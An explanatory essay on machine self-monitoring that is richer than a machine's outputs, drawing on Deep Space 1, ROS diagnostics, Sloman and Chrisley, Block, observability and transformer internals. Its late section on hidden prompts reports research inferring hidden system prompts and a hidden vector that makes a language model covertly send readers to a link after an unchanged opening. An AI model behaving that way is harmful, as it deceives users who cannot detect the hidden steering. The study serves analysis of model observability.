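# Machine self-monitoring that is richer than its outputs

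## The question and the parts of the machine it concerns

Self-monitoring in a machine is a process that detects, classifies or evaluates other processes in the same machine. An operating system that tracks free memory monitors itself, and so does a robot that checks the temperature of its motors. An observer without special instruments has only the machine's outputs to go on, such as text, movement or a display. Self-monitoring is richer than output when the monitor distinguishes internal conditions that the output does not distinguish. This possibility interests philosophers because it resembles the familiar claim that people experience more than they can put into words. It also matters in practice because operators often judge a machine's condition by what it prints.

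Suppose a warehouse robot runs monitoring software that checks 5,000 intermediate values every second, including motor currents, wheel slip, and the confidence of each object detection. The robot's only output about itself is one line of text on a supervisor's screen. On Monday the left wheel draws a little more current than usual, and the monitor tightens its alarm limit. On Tuesday the vision software is slow to identify what is in front of the camera, and the monitor gives it more processor time. The supervisor reads "Status: OK" on both days.

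Real robots come close to this. In ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software, each hardware driver publishes a status of OK, WARN or ERROR, as mjcarroll (2012) explained in a forum answer. According to ROS's *diagnostic_aggregator* documentation, another program sorts these messages into groups and displays the highest level in each, so an operator can see at a glance which part of the robot has failed.

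The robot illustrates two separate claims. The first is that a machine's internal state, meaning the values it holds at a given moment, is richer than its output. This is true of almost any computer. A pocket calculator working out a square root passes through many intermediate values but displays one number, and nothing in it needs to classify those values. The second, less trivial claim is that some process in the machine responds differently to two conditions, but the output doesn't show the difference. If m(s) is how the monitor classifies a state s, and o(s) is the output that follows, then monitoring is richer than output wherever two states s and t have m(s) ≠ m(t) but o(s) = o(t). In a robot with 5,000 changing values whose monitor reads only the battery voltage and prints it, the monitoring is no richer than the output, even though the state is.

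### A monitor with four tones

Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in October 1998, carried a working version of the warehouse robot's arrangement. Software on board assessed the probe's health and chose one of four radio tones, which stood for "nominal", "interesting", "important" and "urgent". JPL's *Beacon monitor operations* compares each tone to a single note on a musical instrument. The aim was to save time on the large antennas that NASA uses to reach distant spacecraft, since small antennas could pick up the tones.

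*Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, the report on the flight by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, lists 76 channels of engineering data that the software monitored, including 35 temperatures and 22 power readings. The software could sample them once a second, much faster than data reached the ground, so it caught events that engineers on Earth normally missed. These events were first noticed because they caused false alarms. Records from the probe's separate fault-protection software, which stores the largest excursion on each of the same sensors, confirmed that they had happened.

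The probe continued to send ordinary telemetry, the stream of measurements that a spacecraft sends home, and a tone other than "nominal" was in effect a request for a telemetry session. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor* that storing all performance data between contacts was impractical and that sending it after a fault would have taken too long, so the software compiled summaries. Engineers could also change what the tones meant by editing a lookup table. A device reset, for example, might count as urgent early in the mission and as merely interesting some months later. The same internal condition would then produce a different tone, even though the monitor detected the same thing.

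The probe had each part that the question involves. Its internal state was whatever values its computers held at a given moment. The health software was the monitor. When a reading crossed a limit, the software stored a summary of the minutes around the event. That summary was a record, which is a stored trace of an internal state that may last or may soon be overwritten. The radio links were output channels, routes by which the probe could affect what an observer saw. Sending a tone and firing a thruster both produced outputs, but only the tone was a report, because it described the probe's own condition.

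Even a rich record can misrepresent the state it came from. The telemetry software on Deep Space 1 treated eight-bit sensor readings, which run from 0 to 255, as signed numbers, so readings of 128 and above became values from −128 to −1. The health software took its data from the telemetry software, so for a sensor whose normal range straddled the midpoint, no pair of alarm limits worked until the team wrote a correction. Aaron Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) makes the point with a voltmeter, which can be wrong about the voltage but not about what its own reading is.

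### Monitoring for control and explicit self-knowledge

In a broad sense, nearly every program monitors itself. Sloman notes that even a test of whether two registers hold the same value uses information about the program's own state, and that the inputs to a unit in a neural network carry information about other units. He thinks most designers mean something more by introspection, and that these cases fall short because the information is transient and too fine-grained. Once the program has taken its branch, the result of the comparison is no longer available. To detect that it is working on a hard problem, or that an hour of search has brought it no closer to a solution, a system has to combine many small facts into a summary, store the summary and compare it with others. Sloman therefore asks for a subsystem that observes the rest of the machine as it runs and describes it in lasting forms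 that serve more than one purpose.

In April 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a workshop on "self-aware" computers that drew a similar distinction. In *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri define self-monitoring as when a system purposefully monitors, evaluates and intervenes in its own processes. This requires no general reasoning, and their examples are operating systems and insects. Explicit self-awareness, or more neutrally "explicit self-knowledge", requires a model of the system itself, in a form that general reasoning can use and that the system can communicate. They distinguish both from self-explanation, the ability to recount and justify one's actions, which doesn't require a full self-model. They illustrate the difference with a comparison from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. A fish adjusts its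 swimming all the time, but it cannot, while at rest, review how it swam and plan to do better.

KRAKEN, a program that questioned people to fill a large knowledge base, at first had no representation of its own goals, of why it was asking a given question, or of the possibility that its questions might annoy the user. Its developers then had it keep a formal record of the whole exchange in the same format as the rest of its knowledge, so that it could apply its ordinary reasoning to the record.

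The workshop's definition requires both that information be available to a system's reasoning and that the system can communicate it to an outside reader. A system can meet the first condition without the second, because the information may have no route to the reader or no form the reader could interpret. Much useful monitoring is for control alone. Amir and colleagues cite a study in which adding a minimal monitoring loop to standard learning algorithms markedly improved their performance after a sudden change in what earned reward, and this did not require the algorithms to report anything. An engineer who finds that a machine closely monitors some quantity therefore cannot conclude that the machine could describe it.

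A system cannot monitor and control everything in itself, because each monitor would need another monitor, without end. Sloman credits this argument to Marvin Minsky. Every design therefore leaves some internal states unmonitored, and the system has no monitoring results to report for those states.

### Five ways for a monitored state to stay out of the output

When a monitor registers a state but the output shows no sign of it, one or more of the following explanations may apply.

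- No causal path leads from the state to the output. The designers of Deep Space 1 meant the "urgent" tone to follow whenever fault protection put the probe into standby, but nobody enabled the software that made the connection. A standby could not by itself set off the tone, however clearly the probe's computers had registered it.
- The channel carries too little. Four tones can separate four conditions, and 76 channels of readings take on vastly more combinations than that. Sloman says the same of a person watching swirling rapids: speech and gesture lack the bandwidth to report all that the person is conscious of.
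- The state is gone before the system can report it. Deep Space 1 sampled its sensors every second, but the record of an alarm held only ten samples at two-minute intervals, a spacing that kept repeated alarms from overflowing the telemetry buffer. Whatever rose and fell between two samples was missing from that record.
- No shared word exists for the state. A robot's monitor might group vibration patterns by statistical similarity and label one group "17". The robot can print "17", and the supervisor learns nothing from it. Sloman and the philosopher Ron Chrisley argued in 2003 that a machine could develop labels for its own perceptual states that no outsider could share.
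- The system could convey the state but does not. A ROS status message has room for a written summary and extra values, and both are optional, as Henkel (2024), in *How is my robot?*, points out. A component that sends a bare "OK" may have had a temperature to add.

A state is inexpressible if the output channel cannot convey it under stated conditions. This can happen because a path is missing, the channel is too narrow, the state has been lost, or there is no word for it. A state is merely unexpressed when the system could have conveyed it but did not, for example when a component leaves its summary blank.

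The phrase "under stated conditions" is needed because whether a state can be expressed depends on the time allowed, the question asked and the training given. A claim that a state is inexpressible is incomplete unless it includes those conditions. Deep Space 1 could not convey the history of its battery temperature by a tone in a half-hour pass, but it could convey a useful summary by telemetry in a session of four to eight hours. Similarly, the label "17" becomes informative once someone has taught the supervisor which vibrations it covers.

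The two findings also need different evidence. One accurate report that depends on the state is enough to show that the state was expressible under the test conditions. Silence shows much less, because a system that cannot convey a state and one that merely does not will both give no report. To distinguish them, an investigator has to change the conditions, such as by asking another question, allowing more time or opening a wider channel, and see whether the system then conveys the information. If every attempt fails, the case for inexpressibility is stronger, but only for the conditions tried.

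### How a transformer produces a token

The terms need more care when applied to language models than to spacecraft, because a language model has no status line and no component called a monitor. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The model splits the text so far into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total that every later stage, called a layer, reads from and adds to. A large model has several dozen layers in a fixed order. The numbers the network computes at a layer are called activations.

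Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions. It computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at that position and each earlier one. Better matches get larger weights, and the weights sum to one. The step then uses these weights to sum a third set of vectors, the values, from the same positions, and adds the result to the stream. The feed-forward network then computes another vector at each position separately and adds it too. Ignoring some rescaling, a vector x that enters a layer becomes x′ = x + A(x, earlier positions) and leaves as x″ = x′ + F(x′), where A is attention and F is the feed-forward network. Attention can't use later positions, so the fiftieth token can draw on the tenth but not the reverse. The model keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in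 the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 3, 2 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. A sampling program then draws one token using these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

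A reader of the finished text sees the token that the program drew, but not the 26 per cent chance that another token had, or the activations behind the scores. In a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,000 numbers, the residual stream alone has 640,000 values at each position across the layers. So the weaker of the two claims, that the state is richer than the output, plainly holds for language models.

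It is harder to settle whether any self-monitoring in a transformer is richer than its output. The engineers of Deep Space 1 wrote its monitor and could point to it in the code. In a transformer, training would have to produce the self-monitoring. It would be a computation in a higher layer, or at a later position, that responds to the earlier processing itself, for instance by classifying it as uncertain or in conflict. Every layer takes in what earlier layers produced, so that alone cannot count as self-monitoring, for the reason Sloman gives about ordinary neural networks. Researchers have to find any such computation by experiment.

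Researchers have also begun to look for a boundary between control and report inside models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) starts from the human case, in which only a small fraction of neural activity is available for deliberate reasoning and speech. Anthropic's companion post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), characterises that fraction as activity people can describe, control and reason with, unlike automatic processing such as keeping one's balance. Hugging Face's explainer on the same work, *J-Space*, describes an intervention that left a model's automatic handling of Spanish intact but disrupted the route by which "Spanish" became available for explicit report and flexible reasoning. If that reading is right, the same fact can guide a model's processing by one route and reach its reports by another.

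None of these distinctions depends on whether machines have experiences. Whether a monitor separates two states, whether a record of the difference survives and whether the difference can reach the output are questions about causes inside a machine. Hugging Face's explainer likens the route to report to what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, the availability of information for report, reasoning and control, but warns that calling the route conscious would be premature. Sloman goes further. He considers "consciousness" too ill-defined for scientific use and would replace questions about it with questions about particular capabilities in particular designs. One can follow his advice about method without accepting his view of the word.

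## Sloman and Chrisley's argument for states that cannot be fully reported

In *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), Sloman and Chrisley set out to explain how a machine could have internal states that it could not fully report, and why it might find those states mysterious. They began with the tentative hypothesis that "consciousness", a word with no well-defined meaning, refers to aspects of information processing in humans and other animals. Designing and building machines would help establish which aspects. If a robot became puzzled about its own experience as people do, its design could show where the puzzlement came from.

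Sloman and Chrisley's argument has four steps. First, a mind consists of many processes running in parallel, and one can be in a particular state without the system's behaviour revealing it. Second, in some designs one process monitors the others, including the early stages of perception. Third, the monitor sorts what it detects into categories it has formed itself. Fourth, these categories have no meaning outside the machine that formed them, so the machine cannot share them. The first three steps are mostly claims about engineering and hold up well. The fourth is more doubtful, and it matters less for an outside reader than it first appears to.

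### Many processes at once

A virtual machine, in Sloman and Chrisley's sense, is a running system whose parts are software, such as a web browser or a chess program. When a chess program drops a plan because it has found a threat to its queen, the threat and the change of plan are events with causes and effects. But an engineer would not see the threat by measuring voltages in the processor. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia*, point out that software engineers often make such hidden events visible while testing and debugging, using methods very different from those that detect physical or chemical states.

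Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A drinks machine that charges two coins, for example, has two states. In the first, a coin produces no drink and moves the machine to the second. In the second, a coin produces a drink and returns the machine to the first. A small table of inputs, outputs and next states completely defines both states, and the whole machine is always in exactly one of them. Sloman and Chrisley call theories that describe the mind this way "atomic state functionalism".

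Their alternative, virtual machine functionalism, allows a system to be in many states at once. A person can be hungry, anxious about a letter and busy steering a bicycle, and each state can begin and end independently. Each is defined by its effect on other parts of the system as well as any effect on behaviour. For example, a browser's spelling checker has found a mistake if it has looked up a word, failed to find it and passed that result to the part that draws a red line, even if the user has minimised the window and no line appears.

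Restricted virtual machine functionalism requires every such sub-state to have some link, however indirect, to the inputs and outputs of the whole system. Sloman and Chrisley favour the unrestricted version, which does not require this link.

### States that behaviour would not show

One of their cases is a process that gathers statistics about events elsewhere in the machine and stores them where nothing else reads them. Under the restricted version, this process has no mental or functional states because its results never reach an output. That is odd, because the process counts and compares exactly as it would if another program read its results, and a programmer could make them available without changing the process. On a real computer, it would also use processor time and might slow other programs slightly. An observer could infer from the delay that something was running, but not what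 the statistics were.

Another case is a reasoning component that passes on its conclusions without its reasons. A route planner might recommend the northern road on Monday because the southern road has roadworks, and on Tuesday because the southern road has a toll. The driver hears the same advice both times, and nobody can recover the reasons from the advice alone. The reasons still affect behaviour, since different ones would often lead to different advice. This counts as self-monitoring only if another part of the machine tracks how the planner reached its conclusion.

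Sloman and Chrisley describe an internal monitor whose states are too complex, and change too fast, for behaviour to show them fully. They call this a bandwidth limitation. Suppose the monitor checks 1,000 features ten times a second, while the machine can describe only one feature a second in speech. The machine may be able to answer a question about any single feature, but in the second that takes, the monitor takes another 10,000 readings.

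The bandwidth case doesn't depend on unrestricted functionalism. Each feature may have a path to the output, and so meet the restricted requirement, even though the machine can't convey all the features before they change. Someone who holds that mental states must have links to behaviour can therefore accept that a machine could have monitored states it cannot fully report. Only the example of the unread statistics depends on the more controversial view, and it is the least interesting one, because one added connection would make the statistics reportable.

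### Meta-management and the early stages of perception

H-CogAff, the architecture Sloman and Chrisley propose for a human-like mind, includes a monitor of this kind. The architecture has three layers that run at the same time. The reactive layer responds directly to what sensors detect, much as a reflex does. The deliberative layer represents situations that do not yet exist, so the system can compare possible actions before taking one. The third layer, meta-management, monitors and evaluates processes elsewhere in the system and can redirect them, for example by interrupting a line of thought that is making no progress. Perception also has several levels, and the central layers can use descriptions of the same scene at different levels of abstraction.

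Their example is a rectangular table top. From most positions in a room, its image on the eye is a four-sided shape with some acute and some obtuse angles, which change as the viewer walks around. The viewer still sees the top as rectangular, which is more useful for someone laying plates on it. If the visual system produces a two-dimensional description on the way to the three-dimensional one, and meta-management has access to both, the system can detect that the appearance is changing while the table is not.

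People can learn to do this, and Chrisley and Sloman mention art school as one way of developing new introspective abilities. The two-dimensional shape is therefore an example of a state that people can learn to express through training. A student who may be able to say only that the table is rectangular before taking drawing lessons can draw its changing angles afterwards.

Access to intermediate stages is always partial. Some sensory details may control a movement and then be overwritten by new data before any record of them reaches higher-level processing. Sloman's later work develops this distinction between transient and lasting information. Other processes are normally inaccessible but can become detectable, as some metabolic processes do during flu. All normal speakers use the acoustic, grammatical and several other levels of language, but Chrisley and Sloman think only expert linguists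 are, or can easily become, aware of every level.

They also distinguish information that people cannot attend to from information that they have not attended to. Someone who sees a familiar face dimly reflected in a window may not notice that the experience includes how far away the face is, but may notice this if the face moves closer. Before then, the information about distance was available but unexpressed. By contrast, people normally cannot attend to the low-level processing of speech sounds.

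The philosopher Gilbert Harman denies that people have access to their perceptual processing in this way. He argues that a viewer of a painting can attend to the paint as well as to the unicorn it depicts, but that someone looking at a tree who tries to attend to the experience itself will find only features of the tree, including how it looks "from here". Chrisley and Sloman reply that a person looking at a monitor can notice that the text is most legible near the point of fixation, and that the legible region moves with the eyes. Nobody takes this to be a feature of the monitor. Chrisley and Sloman offer the example as a reason to doubt Harman's view, not as a refutation, and the dispute about human introspection remains open. The question is easier for a robot, because its designers can give one component access to the two-dimensional description or withhold it, and can check whether that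 component responds to the difference.

A further problem is that a system may stop having an experience when it begins to introspect, which would leave it nothing to introspect on. Chrisley and Sloman reply that people can see a star that ceased to exist long ago, so the object of an observation need not still exist. They add that a virtual machine can be in several states at once, so a state can overlap with the monitoring of it. Finally, they suggest that a system might inspect the stored structures that would produce a state. For example, a computer that isn't running Firefox still has the Firefox code on its disk, and this code helps to determine what happens when someone clicks the icon.

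Overlap is the best of these answers for machines, because engineers already build monitors that run alongside the processes they check. Stored code is a poorer substitute for the state itself. Firefox's code determines what all runs of the program have in common, but it does not record which pages a user had open last Tuesday.

### Concepts that only one machine can use

The machines described so far lack either a connection or the capacity to convey everything in time. The last step of the argument concerns a machine that has both, but whose categories would mean nothing to anyone else.

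In *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, Sloman (2002) argues that everyday concepts of mind tacitly assume some architecture. The 2003 paper distinguishes two ways a concept can depend on an architecture. An architecture-based concept helps a theorist describe what a design can do. For example, an engineer can apply the concept "out of memory" to any computer. An architecture-driven concept is one that a design makes available to the machine itself.

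Suppose machine A has a meta-management layer that groups readings from its internal sensors through a self-organising process, which needs no teacher or ready-made labels. Call one of the resulting concepts Cₐ. Its meaning for A depends only on its place among A's other concepts and on the history that produced them. Nobody has defined Cₐ by pointing to an object or describing a mechanism.

Sloman and Chrisley hold that A cannot share its concept even with a machine B that has the same architecture and an identical history, and has formed a matching concept, C_b. Cₐ applies to what A's internal sensors deliver, and those sensors cannot classify B's states. On their account, A can wonder whether B has an experience that falls under a concept related to B as Cₐ is related to A, but it makes no sense for A to wonder whether B has experiences of type Cₐ. They call such concepts "causally indexical",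 a term from the philosopher John Campbell. An indexical is a word such as "I" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it and where.

Colour words can have meanings that don't depend on any one speaker, because speakers apply them to the same physical objects. Two people can both point at a strawberry and call it "red". A concept that one machine applies only to its own states has no such shared reference point.

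Sloman and Chrisley use this argument to explain qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. Many philosophers describe qualia as private and impossible to put into words. Eliminativists argue that nothing has the properties that defenders of qualia attribute to them, and conclude that qualia do not exist. Chrisley and Sloman accept the premise but not the conclusion. They propose that the word "qualia" refers to properties of the virtual machine states that cause people to talk about qualia. People can refer to these properties while being wrong about them, just as the ancients could refer to gold while holding a mistaken theory of it.

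On this view, an observer with suitable tools could in principle compare the states, because the states are public and only a way of thinking about them is private. A machine that classified its states using the concept Cₐ would be likely to mistake the concept's privacy for a property of the states. Chrisley and Sloman note that the AI researcher Drew McDermott adopted this account in 2007.

### Whether such concepts can become public

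The most obvious way to make a private concept public is to refer to a shared cause. If A and B both face a ripe strawberry, A may classify its resulting state as Cₐ and B its own as C_b. The two machines could then agree on a name for "the state that ripe strawberries put me in", and the strawberry would give the name a public meaning.

Sloman and Chrisley's argument allows for this because it covers only concepts that the machine does not define even partly in terms of underlying causes, such as external objects or an assumed architecture. That condition protects the argument but greatly reduces its scope. Many perceptual states have regular external causes, and a machine that communicated with others would have good reason to define its concepts by them. The argument applies best to states with no such cause. Sloman and Chrisley could also reply that A would still have Cₐ after learning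 the public name, and would then have two concepts of the same state. This reply leaves open what B, or an engineer, would still be missing.

An outside comparison suggests that they would be missing very little. Suppose an engineer feeds the same sensor readings to both machines' classifiers and finds that A's group 17 covers the same readings as B's group 4. Repeating this for every group gives the engineer a conversion table. Anyone with the table can interpret A's labels, as the supervisor could once someone had explained the vibration groups, and can tell which label B would have used. The table therefore makes every distinction that A has drawn available to others.

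Chrisley and Sloman would agree that the engineer has compared the states, but would deny that the table translates the concept. They discuss a standard on which one thought translates another only if both contain the same concept. Harman's looser standard allows translation between concepts with similar functions. The strict standard makes privacy almost automatic, because a concept that can apply only to A's states cannot also be B's concept. Similarly, two people in different rooms refer to different places when each says "It's cold here", but they can still tell each other the temperature.

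Sloman and Chrisley's comparison with physics can support either side. They liken asking whether two individuals have the same qualia to asking whether two locations are the same when their frames of reference are in relative motion. A cup on a moving train stays in one place relative to the train but not relative to the ground, so "Is it in the same place?" has no answer until someone chooses a frame. However, anyone who knows the train's speed v can convert between the frames. If they coincide at time zero, a position x on the train corresponds to x + vt on the ground at time t. The engineer's table allows a similar conversion between the two machines.

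Pete Mandik's criticism of a related theory raises the same difficulty. He considers Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment has never seen colour, and her colleague Cheri, who has. Mandik argues that if the two were exact duplicates in body and experience, each could know what it was like to be the other, despite being two people. Chrisley and Sloman answer that in their sense even physical duplicates lack this knowledge, and that the idea of "experiential duplicates" is incoherent. Their answer follows from their strict standard but gives little reason to adopt it. Mandik's objection remains strong for anyone who cares about what the two people can learn about each other.

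Private concepts therefore limit what the machine can convey by labels alone, but not what an outsider can learn by examining the machine. Limited bandwidth is more serious in this respect, because the missing detail never reaches the reader, however well the reader understands the labels.

### Evolution, detection and falsifiability

Sloman and Chrisley consider the objection that evolution would not select states that have no effects. The objection has some force against the unread statistics, but natural selection can favour a monitor for the control it provides, even if most of its detail never affects behaviour. Useful mechanisms also have by-products, such as the sound the heart makes as it pumps blood. The objection doesn't apply to machines that people design, where a logging routine can keep running for years after people stop reading its log. For living things, Chrisley and Sloman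 accept that a good theory must also explain how natural processes could have produced the states it describes.

Another objection is that nobody could detect such states. Sloman and Chrisley reply that a machine's designer can know they occur, because the designer knows which processes are running. A programmer can also attach a debugger, although Chrisley and Sloman warn that observing a process may alter it. For instance, adding a line that prints a variable can change a program's timing enough to make a fault disappear.

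The reply is convincing for a program that its author understands. It is weaker for a brain or a trained neural network, because nobody wrote the relevant processes, and working back from a running system's activity to its design ("decompiling" it) can be extremely difficult. Even then, the difficulty of finding out about a state doesn't show that the state is absent.

Critics who call the theory unfalsifiable conflate two claims that Chrisley and Sloman separated in 2016. Their "key claim" is that virtual machine states of a certain kind would have properties that make them suitable referents for "qualia". This is a claim about possible designs, and critics can challenge it by examining those designs. Their "key hypothesis", which is empirical, is that humans and some other animals have such states. Research might show that talk about qualia has many unrelated causes with nothing sufficiently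 unified behind them. "Qualia" would then refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, and Chrisley and Sloman say they would be pushed towards eliminativism.

Sloman and Chrisley note that if the claim is true but the hypothesis is false, engineers could still build robots with the required states, and those robots would have qualia even though their makers did not.

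This reply makes the theory testable in principle, but Chrisley and Sloman don't specify how unified the causes would have to be, so researchers could disagree about whether a given finding refutes the theory. The narrower claim that a machine can monitor more than it can report avoids this problem, because researchers can test it one machine and one output channel at a time.

### Block's distinction and Sloman's case against it

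Many philosophers would accept all of this and still say that it leaves out feeling. David Chalmers, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, argues that even a complete account of discrimination, internal access and verbal report may not explain why experience accompanies these functions. In *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, Harnad (2003) says he thinks that robots indistinguishable from people in what they can do would probably feel, but that nobody could ever be sure that they do or explain how or why.

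This objection can be put in terms of Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, control and report, while phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience. Block thinks that either might occur without the other. Someone deep in conversation may suddenly realise that a drill outside has been running for some time. On Block's reading, the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access conscious of it only at that moment.

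Block bases his example of access without feeling on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing an object but can guess facts about it much better than chance. He imagines a patient who learns to make such guesses without prompting. The patient could then use the information in reasoning and speech, but would have no experience of seeing the object.

In 2010, Sloman rejected the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. He complained that researchers use the two terms inconsistently and often talk past one another, unaware that their assumptions are controversial. In a longer background paper, he argued that something like access consciousness is a suitable subject for science, but that the concept of phenomenal consciousness is "semantically flawed". He compared it with the phrase "being at exactly the same point of space at two different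 times", which is grammatical but has no definite meaning without a frame of reference.

The argument can be put as a dilemma. If phenomenal states have no effects, they cannot prompt people to talk about them, so the talk is no evidence for them. If they do have effects, because people notice, compare and describe them, then they seem to be part of the machinery of access. Sloman also wanted a theory to account for the disagreement itself. As Conscious Robots' *Third Issue of the IJMC* summarised his standard, the theory had to give a common explanation for the thinking of materialists, functionalists and those who find consciousness permanently mysterious. No design so far came close.

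A defender of Block can challenge the second half of the dilemma by arguing that phenomenal consciousness can have effects without being defined by them. Pain makes people flinch, but it may not follow that pain is just a disposition to flinch. A concept can also be useful before it has a precise definition. People identified gold by examples long before they knew its atomic structure, and Block likewise introduces phenomenal consciousness through examples. Chrisley and Sloman rely on much the same principle when they let "qualia" refer to whatever suitably unified states cause talk of qualia. If that is enough for "qualia", Sloman needs a further reason to say it is not enough for "phenomenal consciousness". His best reason is that Block, unlike Chrisley and Sloman, sets aside the causal role that would help investigators find what the term refers to.

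Others doubt Block's suggestion that the two kinds of consciousness can occur separately. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks in his lecture slides whether phenomenal consciousness is simply a kind of access, since Block finds a "me-ness" in it that seems to require the subject to have access to the phenomenal properties. In *Explaining the phenomena*, Peter Carruthers finds it very hard to believe that people with blindsight have phenomenally conscious visual experiences that they cannot be aware of, so he assumes that only access-conscious states can be phenomenally conscious. He makes clear that this is a judgement about plausibility. Block's supporters look for better evidence in experiments with brief visual displays, where people seem to see more than they can report.

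In *Engineering Philosophy*, a published commentary on Sloman's 2010 article, Legg observes that philosophers are reluctant to cede the concept of consciousness to biologists, AI theorists or robotics engineers. In the abstract (2009), she describes his approach as an "original vision" of philosophical inquiry, which maps the range of possible designs behind a contested concept.

That approach has a clear advantage for studying self-monitoring, whichever side is right about feeling. Block's "access" groups together several kinds of availability, and a machine can have one without the others. In one robot, a component that detects a drill might adjust the microphone but have no link to the planner. In another, the planner might receive the information but have no link to speech. Neither robot would report the drill, but an engineer would have to repair a different connection in each.

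## How much of an internal state an output can carry

A display can sometimes reveal the state of a monitor that isn't connected to it, because the monitor may influence another component that is. Control engineers test for this using observability, a measure of how well someone can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept around 1960.

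### A monitor that the display does not show

The standard test for whether outputs determine a system's starting state covers linear systems, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones. The state at step k is a list of n numbers, xₖ. A matrix A updates the state, so that xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ, and a matrix C produces the output, yₖ = Cxₖ. The observer knows A and C but not the starting state x₀, and sees Cx₀, CAx₀, CA²x₀, and so on. The engineer stacks C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix and finds its rank, the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is n, the outputs determine the starting state. If it is lower, some different starting states produce the same outputs forever.

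Suppose a robot has a load signal a that halves at each step and a monitor m that keeps a running total of a. The robot displays only a. With the state written as (a, m), the matrices are A = [[0.5, 0], [1, 1]] and C = [1, 0]. Then CA = [0.5, 0], which is half of C, so the observability matrix has rank 1. If a starts at 8, the display shows 8, 4, 2, 1. The monitor m runs through 0, 8, 12, 14 if it starts at 0, and through 5, 13, 17, 19 if it starts at 5. An observer can't tell which of these happened from the display, however many readings they take. But anyone who knows the design and the starting value of m can calculate m at every step by adding the earlier displayed values to that starting value.

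If m now feeds back on a with a weight of 0.1, as a monitor used for control would, the top row of A and CA both become [0.5, 0.1], and the rank rises to 2. Two successive outputs are then enough to calculate m₀, because y₁ = 0.5y₀ + 0.1m₀ and therefore m₀ = 10(y₁ − 0.5y₀). If the display reads 8 and then 4.5, m started at 5. The robot still has no output that describes the monitor, but an observer can infer the monitor's state from its effect on the load.

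This works only if the display is exact. Suppose it rounds to whole numbers:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, if m starts at 0 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.78 | 3.13 |
| a, if m starts at 2 | 8 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.97 | 3.22 | 3.63 |
| Display, if m starts at 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Display, if m starts at 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The two displays agree for five readings. From the first two, 8 and 4, an observer could conclude only that m started between −7.5 and 7.5, because the feedback weight is so small that solving for m multiplies an error in the second reading by ten. The difference appears at the sixth reading because the feedback makes the values grow. In a system that settles down, the difference could fade before it changed a digit. The rank is 2 throughout, so an engineer cannot predict from the rank test alone what a coarse display will show,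 or how soon.

### Observability with a hidden prompt

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of observability to language models, treating the model's token-by-token loop as the system to be observed. If the model picks tokens by a fixed rule and the user can see the whole text, only one sequence of activations is consistent with that text. The proof is short because the state that the loop carries forward is the text itself, which the user can see.

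The result fails when part of the text is hidden. Providers often place a "system prompt", instructions that users do not see, before the user's message. Liu and colleagues tried 100 system prompts of one token each, with ordinary sentences as user prompts, and observed up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of system prompts that led to identical output made up about 35 per cent of the total for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. In a further test on GPT-2, they optimised the user prompt to tell the system prompts apart, and the largest group shrank to about 1 per cent. An observer who can choose the question may therefore learn far more than one who only watches. The percentages are a poor guide to commercial systems, since a single stray token tends to affect a model's output less than a page of instructions does.

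Outputs that have been identical so far can still diverge later. Liu and colleagues also optimised a hidden vector, used in place of a system prompt, that left the opening of LLaMA-2-7B's answer to a question unchanged but made the model then direct the reader to a link. Until the link appeared, the user could not tell from the text whether the vector was in use.

### Storage and information

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. One residual-stream vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Spelling out that vector would take roughly 3,900 tokens, and it covers only one position at one layer.

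The 65,536 bits measure the storage space the vector occupies. Information in Claude Shannon's sense depends instead on which values could have occurred and how likely each one was. If a quantity takes value i with probability pᵢ, its entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is the average number of bits needed to identify the value. A memory chip that always holds zeros has zero entropy, even if it stores millions of bits. Tokens also carry less than their maximum of 17 bits, which would require all 128,000 to be equally likely. The toy distribution of 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent has an entropy of about 1.03 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for three equally likely tokens.

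*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more realistic formula for the capacity of a vector, d_eff log₂ B, where d_eff is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and B is the number of distinguishable values per coordinate. If 500 of the 4,096 coordinates varied independently and later layers could distinguish four values in each, the capacity would be 1,000 bits, or about 59 tokens.

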